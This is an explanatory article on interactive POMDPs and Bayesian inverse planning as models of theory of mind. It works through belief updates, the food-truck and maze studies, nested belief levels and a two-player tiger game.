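# Inferring agents' beliefs and goals from their actions and speech with interactive POMDPs

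## What does an observer infer, and from what evidence?

An interactive partially observable Markov decision process (interactive POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes decisions while unsure about the world and about the minds of the other agents in it. In planning, the model is used to compute what an agent should do, given its beliefs and goals. Cognitive scientists and AI researchers also use it in reverse, to infer what people believe and want from what they did and said. Much of the method for this inference already exists for the ordinary POMDP, a simpler model with only one agent.

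*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test questions about simulated household scenes, describes a scene in which David carries a book to the bedroom and puts it on the desk, and Sarah then moves it to the coffee table. An observer who saw all of this still could not tell whether Sarah was helping David or hindering him. She was probably helping if she thought he wanted the book on the coffee table, even if she was wrong about that, and probably hindering if she thought he wanted it on the desk. The opposite pairings don't fit the move, because a helper would not take the book away from where she thought David wanted it, and a hinderer would not put it there. Sarah may also have wanted the book on the coffee table for reasons unrelated to David. From the move, the observer can therefore infer something about which belief goes with which goal, but rather little about either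 alone.

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to agents, and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. The term goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because whoever infers them can use them to make predictions. In their first experiment, they showed a chimpanzee videotapes of a person struggling to reach bananas, then offered her two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She picked the right one on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff acknowledged that this result could not settle whether she attributed a purpose and some knowledge to the actor. She might only have recognised a familiar sequence and completed it, or chosen what she would have done herself.

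The mathematical version of their definition represents mental states as unobserved variables and the theory as a probabilistic model of how those variables produce behaviour.

### From mind to behaviour

A POMDP describes one agent acting in a world that it cannot fully see. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with a robot in an office building, where the wheels slip and one corridor looks much like another. The model has six parts:

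- a set of states $S$, the ways the world might be;
- a set of actions $A$;
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$, how good it is for the agent to take action $a$ in state $s$;
- a set of observations $\Omega$;
- an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

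Since the agent cannot see the state, it carries a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to every state. After each action it revises this belief in two stages. It first works out where the action probably took it, starting from each state it might have been in. It then weights every possible result by how well that result fits the new observation, and rescales the numbers so that they sum to one:

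$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of an agent in a corridor of four squares, numbered from west to east, with the goal on square 3. The other three squares look identical. A step east succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes the agent west, but the agent stays in place if a wall at either end blocks its move. At first, the agent considers squares 1, 2 and 4 equally likely. After it steps east and does not see the goal, it assigns probability 0.100 to square 1 and 0.450 each to squares 2 and 4. After a second step east without seeing the goal, the probabilities are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent has seen only identical squares, but it is fairly confident that it is on square 4, because a step east from square 2 would most likely have brought it to the goal, which it would have seen.

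Once an agent has computed its belief correctly, its past actions and observations add no information about the present state. An observer can therefore explain the agent's next action from its current belief and goal, without separately accounting for how the past affects each choice.

Here, a goal is whatever the agent's reward favours. An agent planning for itself knows its own reward, so its policy, the rule for choosing actions, only needs its beliefs as input. An observer does not know the agent's reward, so it needs a policy that also takes the goal as input. This policy, written $\pi(a \mid b,g)$, gives the probability that an agent with belief $b$ and goal $g$ takes action $a$.

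To get such a policy, the modeller first computes the value $Q(b,a,g)$ of each action, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plans well afterwards. This value includes the later benefit of any information the action provides, so the POMDP has no separate category for information-gathering actions. For example, walking over to look behind a wall takes effort, but what the agent sees may lead to a better choice later that makes up for it.

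A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest value. That assumption is too brittle for inference: one stumble, and the observer would have to give the agent's true goal a probability of zero, permanently. Most of the work in this area uses the softmax choice rule instead:

$$\pi(a \mid b,g) = \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\,Q(b,a,g)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\!\big(\beta\,Q(b,a',g)\big)}$$

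The agent is exponentially more likely to choose better actions, and the parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably it picks the best one. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and at large $\beta$ it almost never errs. Real people may or may not err in this pattern.

### From behaviour back to mind

Planning runs from mind to behaviour: fix the belief and the goal, and the policy gives a probability for every action. The observer has the action and wants the belief and the goal. Bayes' rule supplies the return journey:

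$$P(b,g \mid a) \propto \pi(a \mid b,g)\,P(b,g)$$

Each candidate pair of belief and goal is a hypothesis. The observer starts with a prior probability for each pair, multiplies it by the probability that an agent with that belief and goal would have acted as the observed agent did, and rescales the results to sum to one. This method is usually called inverse planning. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) treats understanding an action as inverting a model of rational behaviour.

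A small example has all the parts. An agent stands in a corridor with an apple two steps to its left and a book two steps to its right, and it knows where both are. It can step left or right, and each step costs 1. If it wants the apple, going left is worth −2. Going right is worth −4, because it would have to come back. If it wants the book, the values are the other way round. The agent steps left. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of that step under "apple" is

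$$\frac{e^{-2}}{e^{-2}+e^{-4}} \approx 0.881,$$

and under "book" it is 0.119. An observer who began with equal priors now gives "apple" a probability of 0.881. A second step left is equally diagnostic, since the right choice still beats the wrong one by 2 under either goal, and it brings the probability to 0.982.

The observer's probability that the agent wants the apple depends on how reliable the observer assumes the agent to be and on the prior. After one step, this probability is 0.982 if the observer assumes a more reliable agent, with $\beta = 2$, but only 0.731 with $\beta = 0.5$. With a prior of 0.1 that the agent wants the apple, the probability would be 0.451 after the first step and 0.858 after the second. Only differences in value affect the inference, so if the apple and the book lay in the same direction, the observer would learn nothing about which one the agent wanted, however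 long the agent walked towards them.

The agent may not know where things are. In that case, it might believe either that the apple is on the left and the book on the right, or the reverse. If the observer initially considers all four combinations of belief and goal equally likely, a step left raises the probability of two of them to 0.44 each: the agent wants the apple and thinks it is on the left, or it wants the book and thinks the book is on the left. The other two fall to 0.06 each. The probability that the agent wants the apple is therefore still one half (0.44 + 0.06). This is the simplest form of the watcher's problem with Sarah. Further evidence about the agent's belief, such as what it could see from where it stood, would help the observer infer its goal.

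*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent sees everything, so its beliefs match the facts. Sixteen people watched dots move through a maze with three marked goals, A, B and C, and rated at various moments which one the dot was heading for. Inverse planning with a single fixed goal correlated with the ratings at 0.82. A version in which the agent could occasionally change its goal reached 0.97, but a crude rule that uses only the latest movement reached 0.96, so the result is not decisive evidence for inverse planning.

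The two best accounts make different predictions on a small set of trials. In some mazes the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B. When the dot walked around the wall anyway and then made a few moves that suited A and B equally well, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because they remembered that the dot had not taken the short cut. Inverse planning also favors A, since an agent that wants B is unlikely to take the detour. The latest-movement rule ignores the detour and rates the two goals about equal. In a second experiment, people saw a whole path and then judged what the dot had been after at an earlier point. The fixed-goal version fell to 0.57, while the changing-goal version stayed at 0.95.

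*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added beliefs to what the observer infers, by replacing an agent that sees everything with a POMDP. In its main scenario, a student leaves his office to buy lunch and can see a Korean food truck parked nearby. He walks past it and around a building to the far parking spot, finds a Lebanese truck there, turns back, and eats at the Korean truck. People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

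The model reaches the same conclusion by splitting the agent's mind into stages. With $s$ for the situation, $o$ for what the agent sees, $b_0$ and $b_1$ for its belief before and after seeing it, and $g$ for its goal:

$$P(b_0,b_1,g,o,s \mid a) \propto \pi(a \mid b_1,g)\;P(b_1 \mid o,b_0)\;P(o \mid s)\;P(b_0,g,s)$$

From right to left, the factors are the observer's prior, what the agent would see from where it stands, how it would revise its belief, and what it would then do. Much of the inference depends on the geometry of the building. The student could not see the far spot from his office, so the detour makes sense only if he hoped to find something there, and his turning back means that the Lebanese truck was not what he hoped for.

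Across 73 scenarios, the model's output correlated with the average judgements of 16 people at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A simplified version that assumes the agent always knows the truth correlated at 0.72 for desires and −0.02 for beliefs. Another version, which assumes that walking takes no effort, correlated at only 0.10 for beliefs. An observer who leaves out one of the variables therefore also gets the others wrong.

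However, a set of simple motion cues, with weights fitted to the data, predicted the belief judgements as well as the full model did (0.77), though it did much worse on desires (0.62). Baker and colleagues also dropped five of the 78 scenarios they had generated because the path made no sense for a rational agent, so the fit covers only behaviour that a rational agent could have produced.

The second experiment in the food-truck study is harder to explain by motion cues alone. The 176 participants saw only the agent's path and its order of preference among three food carts, and had to infer where the carts were. The same inverse-planning model, which Baker and colleagues had not designed for this task, correlated with participants' answers at 0.91, against 0.61 for the motion cues. People used the agent's behaviour to infer parts of the world they could not see, and inverse planning accounts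 for how they did so.

The approach has since moved from grid worlds to simulated homes. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 600 questions about a person searching such a home. Each question asks either about the person's goal, given an assumption about their belief, or about their belief, given an assumption about their goal. If a man who wants salmon walks past the fridge, searches elsewhere without success and still does not go back, he probably thinks there is no salmon in the fridge. In a recent survey, *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) calls the Bayesian approach the mainstream way of handling uncertainty in the field.

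### When the observed agent is reading someone else

In all of these studies, the person being observed deals with objects, which have no beliefs of their own. The student's beliefs, for example, are about trucks. Sarah is responding to David, or to what she thinks he wants, and a single-agent model cannot represent that. The best explanation it can produce is the third reading of her behaviour, that she wants the book on the coffee table.

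This reading fits the one move that the watcher saw but mispredicts the next. Suppose David carries the book back to the desk. If Sarah simply likes books on coffee tables, or wants to annoy him, she will move it again. If she was trying to help, she has just learned that she misread him and will leave the book alone. A fixed preference about the book's location can't produce that change of behaviour, which comes from a change in her belief about David's goal.

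An observer can model another agent as noise in the environment. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) examines this approach using a game in which an agent must open one of two doors. One door hides a prize worth 10, and the other hides a tiger, which carries a penalty of 100. The agent can listen for a growl at a penalty of 1, but it mishears 15 per cent of the time. The model represents a second player only as a fixed probability of 0.1 per turn that each door is opened. Two growls in a row from the left are then weaker evidence than they would be without the second player, who may have opened a door between them. A more lasting problem is that the probability stays at 0.1. However many rounds they play, the first agent cannot learn whether the second is patient or reckless, because its beliefs are only about the tiger and the doors.

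Shi and colleagues tested the single-agent approach on their own questions about pairs of people like Sarah and David. They used the inverse-planning system that Jin and colleagues had built for one person in a kitchen, which had performed best on that earlier test. The system scored 33.9 per cent, about what guessing among the three options would score, while people scored 93.5 per cent. Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to the system's lack of variables for social goals, such as helping and hindering, and for beliefs about another person's goal. They add that it relies on hand-designed symbols, which limit its use in new settings, so the missing variables may not explain the whole failure.

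The more obvious fix is to add social goals. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) did this early, by inverting a planning model with several agents to infer whether one was helping or hindering another. The food-truck model does not do this. Baker and colleagues describe their observer and agent as a special case of an interactive POMDP in which the modelling is only one level deep, so the observer models the student, who models nobody. They left beliefs about other agents' beliefs to future work, as Premack and Woodruff had in 1978 with sentences like "Mary knows that John thinks he will win". To explain Sarah's behaviour, the observer needs a hidden state that includes her beliefs about David as well as her beliefs about the book.

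## How does an interactive POMDP represent beliefs about beliefs?

In an ordinary POMDP, an agent's belief is a probability distribution over states of the world. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP, a belief is still a distribution over states, but each state also includes a model of the other agent. That model can contain the other agent's own beliefs, so the first agent can have beliefs about what the other agent believes.

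In one of Sarah's interactive states, the book is on the desk, and David knows this and wants it on the coffee table. In another, the book is also on the desk, but David wants it there. Sarah can see the book, so she is certain about the physical part of the state and uncertain only about David.

### States that contain a mind

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi write their definition from the point of view of one agent, $i$, who interacts with another agent, $j$. The interactive POMDP of $i$ has six parts, like the single-agent version:

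- a set of interactive states $IS_i = S \times M_j$, where $S$ is the set of physical states and $M_j$ the set of possible models of $j$;
- a set of joint actions $A = A_i \times A_j$, each consisting of one action by $i$ and one by $j$;
- a transition function $T_i(s,a,s')$, the probability that joint action $a$ in physical state $s$ leads to physical state $s'$;
- a set of observations $\Omega_i$ that $i$ can make;
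- an observation function $O_i(s',a,o_i)$, the probability that $i$ observes $o_i$ after joint action $a$ has led to $s'$;
- a reward function $R_i(is,a)$, which may depend on the whole interactive state $is$.

With three or more agents, each state holds a model of every agent other than $i$.

A model of $j$ can be any computable rule that turns what $j$ has observed so far into probabilities for what $j$ will do. Subintentional models do this without attributing beliefs or goals to $j$. The simplest, the no-information model, gives every action the same probability. Fictitious play, an idea from the theory of learning in games, assumes that $j$ draws its actions from a fixed but unknown distribution, which $i$ can estimate by counting $j$'s past actions. A finite-state controller, such as a vending machine, can also react to what it observes.

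An intentional model describes $j$ as an agent that has beliefs and preferences and chooses rationally. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also call it a type, and split it into two parts:

$$\theta_j = \langle b_j, \hat\theta_j \rangle$$

Here $b_j$ is $j$'s belief, and $\hat\theta_j$ is its frame, which contains everything else needed to work out what $j$ should do: its actions, its possible observations, how it thinks the world works, how well it perceives, its rewards and its optimality criterion. The optimality criterion determines how $j$ adds up rewards over time. For example, $j$ might count rewards over a fixed number of steps, or over an unlimited number with less weight on later rewards. An agent's goal is part of its frame, so if Sarah is unsure what David wants, she is unsure about his frame.

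The term "type" comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1967 developed a way to analyse games in which players lack information about one another. A player's type is all the private information that bears on its decisions. If beliefs are private too, then one player's type includes beliefs about the other players' types, which include beliefs in turn. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi apply this notion to planning over many steps. In the standard treatment of such games, chance assigns the types at the start, but in an interactive POMDP $j$'s belief changes with everything $j$ observes, so $i$ has to track those changes.

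In this form of the model, however, only the belief changes. The frame stays fixed, so the model cannot represent David changing his mind about where he wants the book. This may be a limitation for modelling how people infer each other's goals. In Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's maze experiment, a model observer that allowed for changing goals fitted people's judgements better than one that assumed a fixed goal.

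Interactive POMDPs also assume that $i$'s actions cannot directly change $j$'s beliefs or preferences (model non-manipulability) and that $i$ cannot directly observe them (model non-observability). The functions listed above encode both assumptions, because $T_i$ gives probabilities only for physical states and $O_i$ depends only on the physical state and the actions. Agent $i$ can therefore change $j$'s beliefs only by changing something $j$ can observe. It can still interfere with $j$'s senses, for example by switching off the light, as long as the physical state includes whether the light is on.

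Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, cite these two assumptions as an example of psychological theory written into a mathematical formalism. They also show how easily a modeller can violate such an assumption by accident. In their example, Zoe wants to meet Ali at a bar but does not know which bar he will choose. A correct model lets her choose based only on what she expects him to do. A modeller might instead write a short program that treats the two choices as random variables and gives extra weight to outcomes in which they match. That program puts the chance of a meeting at nearly 100 per cent, which would require Zoe to know where Ali was going.

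The reward function has no such restriction and may depend on the model of $j$ as well as on the physical state. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi mention this only in passing and add that usually only the physical state will matter. But if Sarah wants to help David, her reward has to depend on his frame, because a book on the coffee table is good when he wants it there and bad when he does not. A hinderer's reward depends on his frame in the opposite way. Because rewards can depend on frames, an interactive POMDP can represent these social goals without being extended.

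### Building the levels from the bottom

If Sarah has beliefs about David's beliefs, and David has beliefs about Sarah's, the nesting never ends. Nobody can compute exactly with infinitely nested beliefs in general, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also define a finitely nested version, which they build up from the lowest level.

A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state. It treats the effects of any other agents' actions as noise in the environment, so its planning problem is an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and about level-0 models of the other agent. A level-2 agent has beliefs about the physical state and about models of the other agent up to level 1, and so on.

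Written out, with $\Delta(X)$ for the set of all probability distributions over $X$ and $SM_j$ for the subintentional models of $j$, the construction starts from

$$IS_{i,0} = S, \qquad \Theta_{j,0} = \{\langle b_{j,0}, \hat\theta_j\rangle : b_{j,0} \in \Delta(IS_{j,0})\}, \qquad M_{j,0} = \Theta_{j,0} \cup SM_j$$

and continues, for every level $l$ from 1 upwards, with

$$IS_{i,l} = S \times M_{j,l-1}, \qquad \Theta_{j,l} = \{\langle b_{j,l}, \hat\theta_j\rangle : b_{j,l} \in \Delta(IS_{j,l})\}, \qquad M_{j,l} = \Theta_{j,l} \cup M_{j,l-1}$$

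The set $\Theta_{j,l}$ contains the types of $j$ at level $l$. The last equation adds the models from all lower levels, so an agent's level limits which models of the other agent it can consider. A level-2 agent can be unsure whether it faces an agent that models it, an agent that models only the physical world, or a simple machine. It cannot consider that the other agent might also be at level 2.

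In the book scene, David is a level-0 agent if he is thinking only about the book. Sarah is at level 1 if she has beliefs about his beliefs and goal, and a watcher who has beliefs about Sarah's beliefs about David is at level 2. A level-0 agent cannot have a social goal, because its reward depends only on its states, which contain no other minds. Helping is a social goal, so Sarah must be at least level 1 to help David, and the watcher must be at least level 2 to consider whether she is helping.

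The space of possible beliefs grows quickly with each level of nesting. Suppose the physical state can take two values, such as a tiger behind the left door or the right. A level-0 belief is a single number between 0 and 1, the probability that the tiger is on the left. A level-1 belief assigns a probability density to each such number for each location of the tiger, so drawing it takes two curves. A level-2 belief is a distribution over pairs of curves. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009) compares nested beliefs to the hierarchical priors of Bayesian statistics, in which the parameters of one distribution have a distribution of their own.

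In his survey of machine theory of mind, Cuzzolin still names interactive POMDPs as the way to model the higher levels in research on inferring rewards from behaviour.

### Updating a belief that contains a belief

An agent in an interactive POMDP updates its belief in the same two stages as an ordinary POMDP agent, prediction and then correction. It must also account for the other agent's action, which affects the next physical state, and for how the other agent's belief has changed.

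Suppose that $i$ takes action $a_i$ and then observes $o_i$. Its new probability for the physical state $s'$, together with a $j$ that has frame $\hat\theta_j$ and new belief $b_j'$, is

$$b_i'(s',b_j',\hat\theta_j) = \eta \sum_{s,\,b_j} b_i(s,b_j,\hat\theta_j) \sum_{a_j} \Pr(a_j \mid b_j,\hat\theta_j)\; T_i(s,a_i,a_j,s')\; O_i(s',a_i,a_j,o_i) \sum_{o_j} O_j(s',a_i,a_j,o_j)\; \tau(b_j,a_j,o_j,b_j')$$

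where $\eta$ rescales the results to sum to one. The formula looks forbidding, but each factor corresponds to one thing that $i$ has to work out.

First, $i$ predicts what $j$ did. The factor $\Pr(a_j \mid b_j,\hat\theta_j)$ is the probability of action $a_j$ for an agent with that belief and frame, which $i$ computes by solving $j$'s planning problem. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that $j$ always picks a best action, choosing with equal probability among ties, so every other action has a probability of zero. Anyone applying the formula to real people would want to use the softmax choice rule instead.

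The transition function $T_i$ then gives the probability that the two actions together led to $s'$.

Next, $i$ works out how $j$'s belief has changed. It cannot see what $j$ observed, so it uses the factor $O_j$, which gives the probability that $j$ observed $o_j$ given the new physical state and both agents' actions. For each possible observation, $i$ simulates $j$'s belief update. The factor $\tau$ is 1 if this update turns $b_j$ into $b_j'$, and 0 otherwise. If $j$ is at level 1, its update includes a prediction of $i$'s actions and a simulated update of $i$'s belief. The same formula applies again, one level down, until it reaches an agent at level 0, whose update is that of an ordinary POMDP. A subintentional model has no belief to revise, so $i$ only adds the predicted observation to the model's observation history.

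Finally, $i$ corrects all these predictions by its own observation, using $O_i$.

The formula sums over every action $j$ might have taken and uses $O_i$ to give more weight to those that fit what $i$ saw or heard. Many game-theoretic models instead assume that $i$ saw what $j$ did.

If Sarah wants to help and David carries the book back to the desk, she learns through this update that she misread him. Carrying it back would be a poor choice if he wanted it on the coffee table, so $\Pr(a_j \mid b_j,\hat\theta_j)$ is small for frames with that goal and larger for frames in which he wants it on the desk. Sarah therefore assigns more probability to the desk being his goal.

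### Choosing actions with such beliefs

An agent with interactive beliefs chooses its actions much as an ordinary POMDP agent does. The value of its situation is the best total of immediate and later reward that it can expect:

$$U(\theta_i) = \max_{a_i} \Big\{ \sum_{is} b_i(is)\, ER_i(is,a_i) + \gamma \sum_{o_i} \Pr(o_i \mid a_i,b_i)\; U(\langle b_i', \hat\theta_i\rangle) \Big\}$$

Here $b_i'$ is the belief that $i$ would have after taking action $a_i$ and observing $o_i$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The term $ER_i$ is the expected immediate reward. It averages $i$'s reward over everything $j$ might do, and weights each of $j$'s actions by its probability under the model of $j$ in that interactive state. If $i$ can change $j$'s later beliefs by doing something that $j$ sees, the second term includes the benefit, so the model needs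 no special provision for deceiving or informing someone.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that three useful properties of POMDPs also hold for interactive POMDPs. The first is that agent $i$'s belief summarises its history, including what it has learned about $j$ and about the physical state.

The second property concerns value iteration, the standard method for computing $U$. It starts from a guess and applies the equation above repeatedly, and each pass shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$. For finitely nested interactive POMDPs, the values converge to a single solution, as they do for POMDPs. With rewards no larger than $R_{\max}$, reaching an error of at most $\varepsilon$ takes

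$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\log\big(R_{\max}/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))\big)}{\log(1/\gamma)} \right\rceil$$

passes. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of up to 100 and a tolerated error of 1, this comes to 66 passes, however many levels the agent models. Each pass gets far more expensive as levels are added, though.

Third, the value function is piecewise linear and convex for any fixed number of steps. Suppose a single agent faces the two doors with one turn left, and let $p$ be its probability that the tiger is on the left. The expected reward for opening the right door is $10p - 100(1-p) = 110p - 100$, which is a straight line in $p$. Opening the left door gives another straight line, and listening gives a flat one at −1. The value of a belief is the height of the highest line at that point, so the function is made of straight pieces and bends upwards where they join. The lines for listening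 and opening the right door cross at $p = 0.9$, so an agent on its last turn opens the right door only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left. In an interactive POMDP, each line becomes a function that is linear in the belief over interactive states. A program can still store a finite set of these functions instead of computing a value for every possible belief.

### The tiger game with two players

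Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a two-player version of the tiger game. Each player can listen or open one of the doors, and the payoffs are as before. If either player opens a door, the game places the tiger behind a random door for the next turn. A player who listens hears a growl, which comes from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. It also hears a creak from the left or the right, which indicates that the other player opened that door, or silence, which indicates that the other player listened. This second signal is correct 90 per cent of the time, and each of the two wrong signals has a probability of 5 per cent. A player who opens a door learns nothing from what it hears on that turn.

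Neither player's payoff depends directly on the other's actions. Player $j$ matters to $i$ only because the tiger moves when $j$ opens a door, so the growls $i$ heard earlier no longer indicate where it is.

In the worked example, $i$ is at level 1 and $j$ at level 0. Player $i$ knows $j$'s frame and is unsure only about $j$'s belief. At the start, $i$ considers both tiger positions equally likely and knows that $j$ does too. Then $i$ listens and hears a growl from the left and no creak.

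To predict $j$'s action, $i$ solves $j$'s problem. A player that gives each side a probability of 0.5 should not open a door, so $j$ must have listened too. The tiger has therefore stayed where it was, and $j$ has heard a growl, but $i$ doesn't know which side it came from. A growl from the left would have raised $j$'s probability for the left to 0.85, and a growl from the right would have lowered it to 0.15. Combining the tiger's two possible locations with $j$'s two possible beliefs gives four combinations, whose predicted probabilities depend on how accurately $j$ hears. For example, the tiger is on the left with a probability of 0.5, and $j$ then hears it there with a probability of 0.85, so the probability of both is 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425.

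Player $i$ then updates on its own observation. A growl from the left with no creak has probability $0.85 \times 0.9 = 0.765$ if the tiger is on the left and $0.15 \times 0.9 = 0.135$ if it is on the right. Player $i$ multiplies its earlier probabilities by these values and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the last column.

| Tiger | $j$'s probability for left | Predicted by $i$ | Probability of what $i$ heard | Updated belief of $i$ |
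|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.765 | 0.7225 |
| left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.765 | 0.1275 |
| right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.135 | 0.0225 |
| right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.135 | 0.1275 |

Adding the first two rows gives a probability of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, just as if $i$ had been alone. But $i$ has also learned about $j$, because the growl is evidence of where the tiger is and $i$ knows that $j$ is listening to the same tiger. Before the growl, $i$ thought $j$ was equally likely to end up leaning left or right. Afterwards, $i$'s probability that $j$ leans left is 0.745 (0.7225 + 0.0225).

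The silence made no difference here, because $i$ was already certain that $j$ had listened.

Suppose that both listen again, and $i$ again hears a growl from the left and no creak. It is now 97 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left. By the same reasoning as before, it assigns a probability of 0.70 to $j$ having heard two growls from the left, 0.26 to one from each side, and 0.04 to two from the right. Two growls from the same side make $j$ more than 90 per cent sure where the tiger is, which is sure enough for it to open a door on its last turn. If one turn remains, $i$ can therefore use its belief about $j$'s belief to predict that $j$ will open the right door with a probability of 0.70, listen with 0.26 and open the left door with 0.04.

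If $i$ starts with no idea what $j$ believes, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi treat every value of $j$'s probability for the left, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. A player on its last turn opens a door only if this probability is below 0.1 or above 0.9, so $i$ expects $j$ to open each door with probability 0.1 and to listen with probability 0.8. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi give the same probabilities to the agent that treats $j$ as noise, so at the start, on a one-turn horizon, the two ways of modelling $j$ lead to the same forecast.

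They soon diverge. Say that $j$ plans only one turn ahead, and $i$ listens and hears a creak from the right. There are three explanations: $j$ opened the right door (prior 0.1, creak probability 0.9), $j$ opened the left door (prior 0.1, creak probability 0.05), or $j$ listened (prior 0.8, creak probability 0.05). Multiplying each prior by its creak probability and rescaling gives a probability of 0.67 that $j$ opened the right door and 0.70 that it opened either door. So the tiger has probably just moved, and $j$, who learned nothing from opening a door, again considers both sides equally likely.

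The creak also suggests that $j$ had been more than 90 per cent sure that the tiger was on the left. The update discards this conclusion, because $j$'s old belief does not affect what happens next. An observer who wants to explain why $j$ opened the door would have to track that belief separately.

In the policy that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compute for three turns, a creak can reverse $i$'s plans. Suppose $i$ starts fairly confident about where the tiger is, but listens anyway and hears a creak. It now expects that $j$ has reset the game and will not open a door in the next two turns. The growl that came with the creak reflects the tiger's new position, so if a second growl comes from the same side, $i$ opens the other door, even if it initially believed the tiger was behind that door.

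Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also compare the rewards that $i$ can expect with a model of $j$'s mind and with only the noise model. With one turn to play, the rewards are the same. With two turns, the agent that models $j$'s mind does better because it knows that $j$ will plan differently on the last turn than on the one before, while the noise model uses the same rates on both. This gain doesn't come from tracking beliefs, and a noise model whose rates varied from turn to turn might recover some of it.

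Tracking $j$'s beliefs starts to help $i$ when there are three turns. Suppose that $i$ begins with no idea what $j$ believes, listens, and hears a growl from the left and no creak. With two turns left, $i$ expects $j$ to open the left door with a probability of about 0.009, to listen with 0.966 and to open the right door with 0.025. The noise model still assigns these actions probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The lack of a creak suggests that $j$ listened, and with turns left, $j$ has reason to wait until it is surer before opening a door. If $j$ does open one, it is more likely to choose the right door because it has probably heard the growl on the left too. With this forecast, $i$ can trust that the tiger will stay put for another turn and that it can combine the evidence from successive growls.

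The agent that models $j$ still expects less than an agent who is alone with the tiger, since predicting $j$ does not stop $j$ from opening doors. The comparison also favours modelling, because $i$ knows everything about $j$ except its belief, including its payoffs, how well it hears and how far ahead it plans, and $j$ behaves exactly as $i$'s model predicts. The example shows how much a correct model of another agent can help, but not how well $i$ would do with a wrong one.

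### Teams and equilibria

An interactive POMDP models the problem from one agent's point of view. The main alternatives model all the agents at once and require stronger assumptions about how the agents are related.

A decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP) describes a team whose members make their own observations and choose their own actions but share one reward function. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) proved that no efficient algorithm can solve such problems in general, even for a team of two. A solution to a Dec-POMDP is a joint policy, which specifies each member's action after every sequence of observations it might make. A central planner computes this policy and gives each member its part before the task starts.

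*Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) describes a team version of the tiger game in which both players receive the prize if either finds it, and the penalty for meeting the tiger is smaller if they open its door together. The players cannot tell each other what they have heard, so they need a plan to coordinate their actions. Neither has to infer what kind of agent the other is, because the plan specifies what the other will do after anything it might hear.

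It is reasonable to assume that a team of robots built by the same engineers shares one reward. But someone watching Sarah and David cannot assume that Sarah shares David's goal, because that is what the watcher wants to find out. An interactive POMDP lets each agent have its own reward, so the watcher can treat cooperation as one hypothesis among several.

When the agents are a team, a Dec-POMDP can have the advantage. Seuken and Zilberstein point out that each agent in an interactive POMDP would need to believe that the others are cooperative, that they believe the same of it, and so on without end, and a finitely nested model cannot represent such a belief. A joint policy avoids this problem because the planner coordinates the agents in advance. Doshi (2012), in *Decision Making in Complex Multiagent Contexts*, calls the two frameworks complementary. Chandra and colleagues likewise argue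 that the better choice depends on the situation, because interactive POMDPs are more general, but many situations don't need that generality and are easier to handle as Dec-POMDPs.

Game theorists usually analyse agents with separate interests by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi object that this is not enough to determine what an agent should do. First, a game can have several equilibria and no clear way to choose between them. For example, two friends who want to meet but cannot call each other are in equilibrium if they both go to the station or both go to the museum. Second, an equilibrium strategy is no guide for a player who has reason to think that the others will not play their equilibrium strategies. An agent in an interactive POMDP forms a belief about what the others will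 do, whether or not they are in equilibrium, and responds to it as well as it can.

An advantage of equilibrium is that each player is right about the others' strategies, so nobody has a reason to change their own. The modeller also does not have to decide how many levels deep the players think, or what they assume about someone at level 0. In an interactive POMDP, the modeller has to make these choices and supply a prior over models of the other agent. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi list the choice of prior among their open problems. An agent that has a poor prior, or that faces somebody who thinks more levels deep than it can represent, may be systematically wrong about what the other will do.

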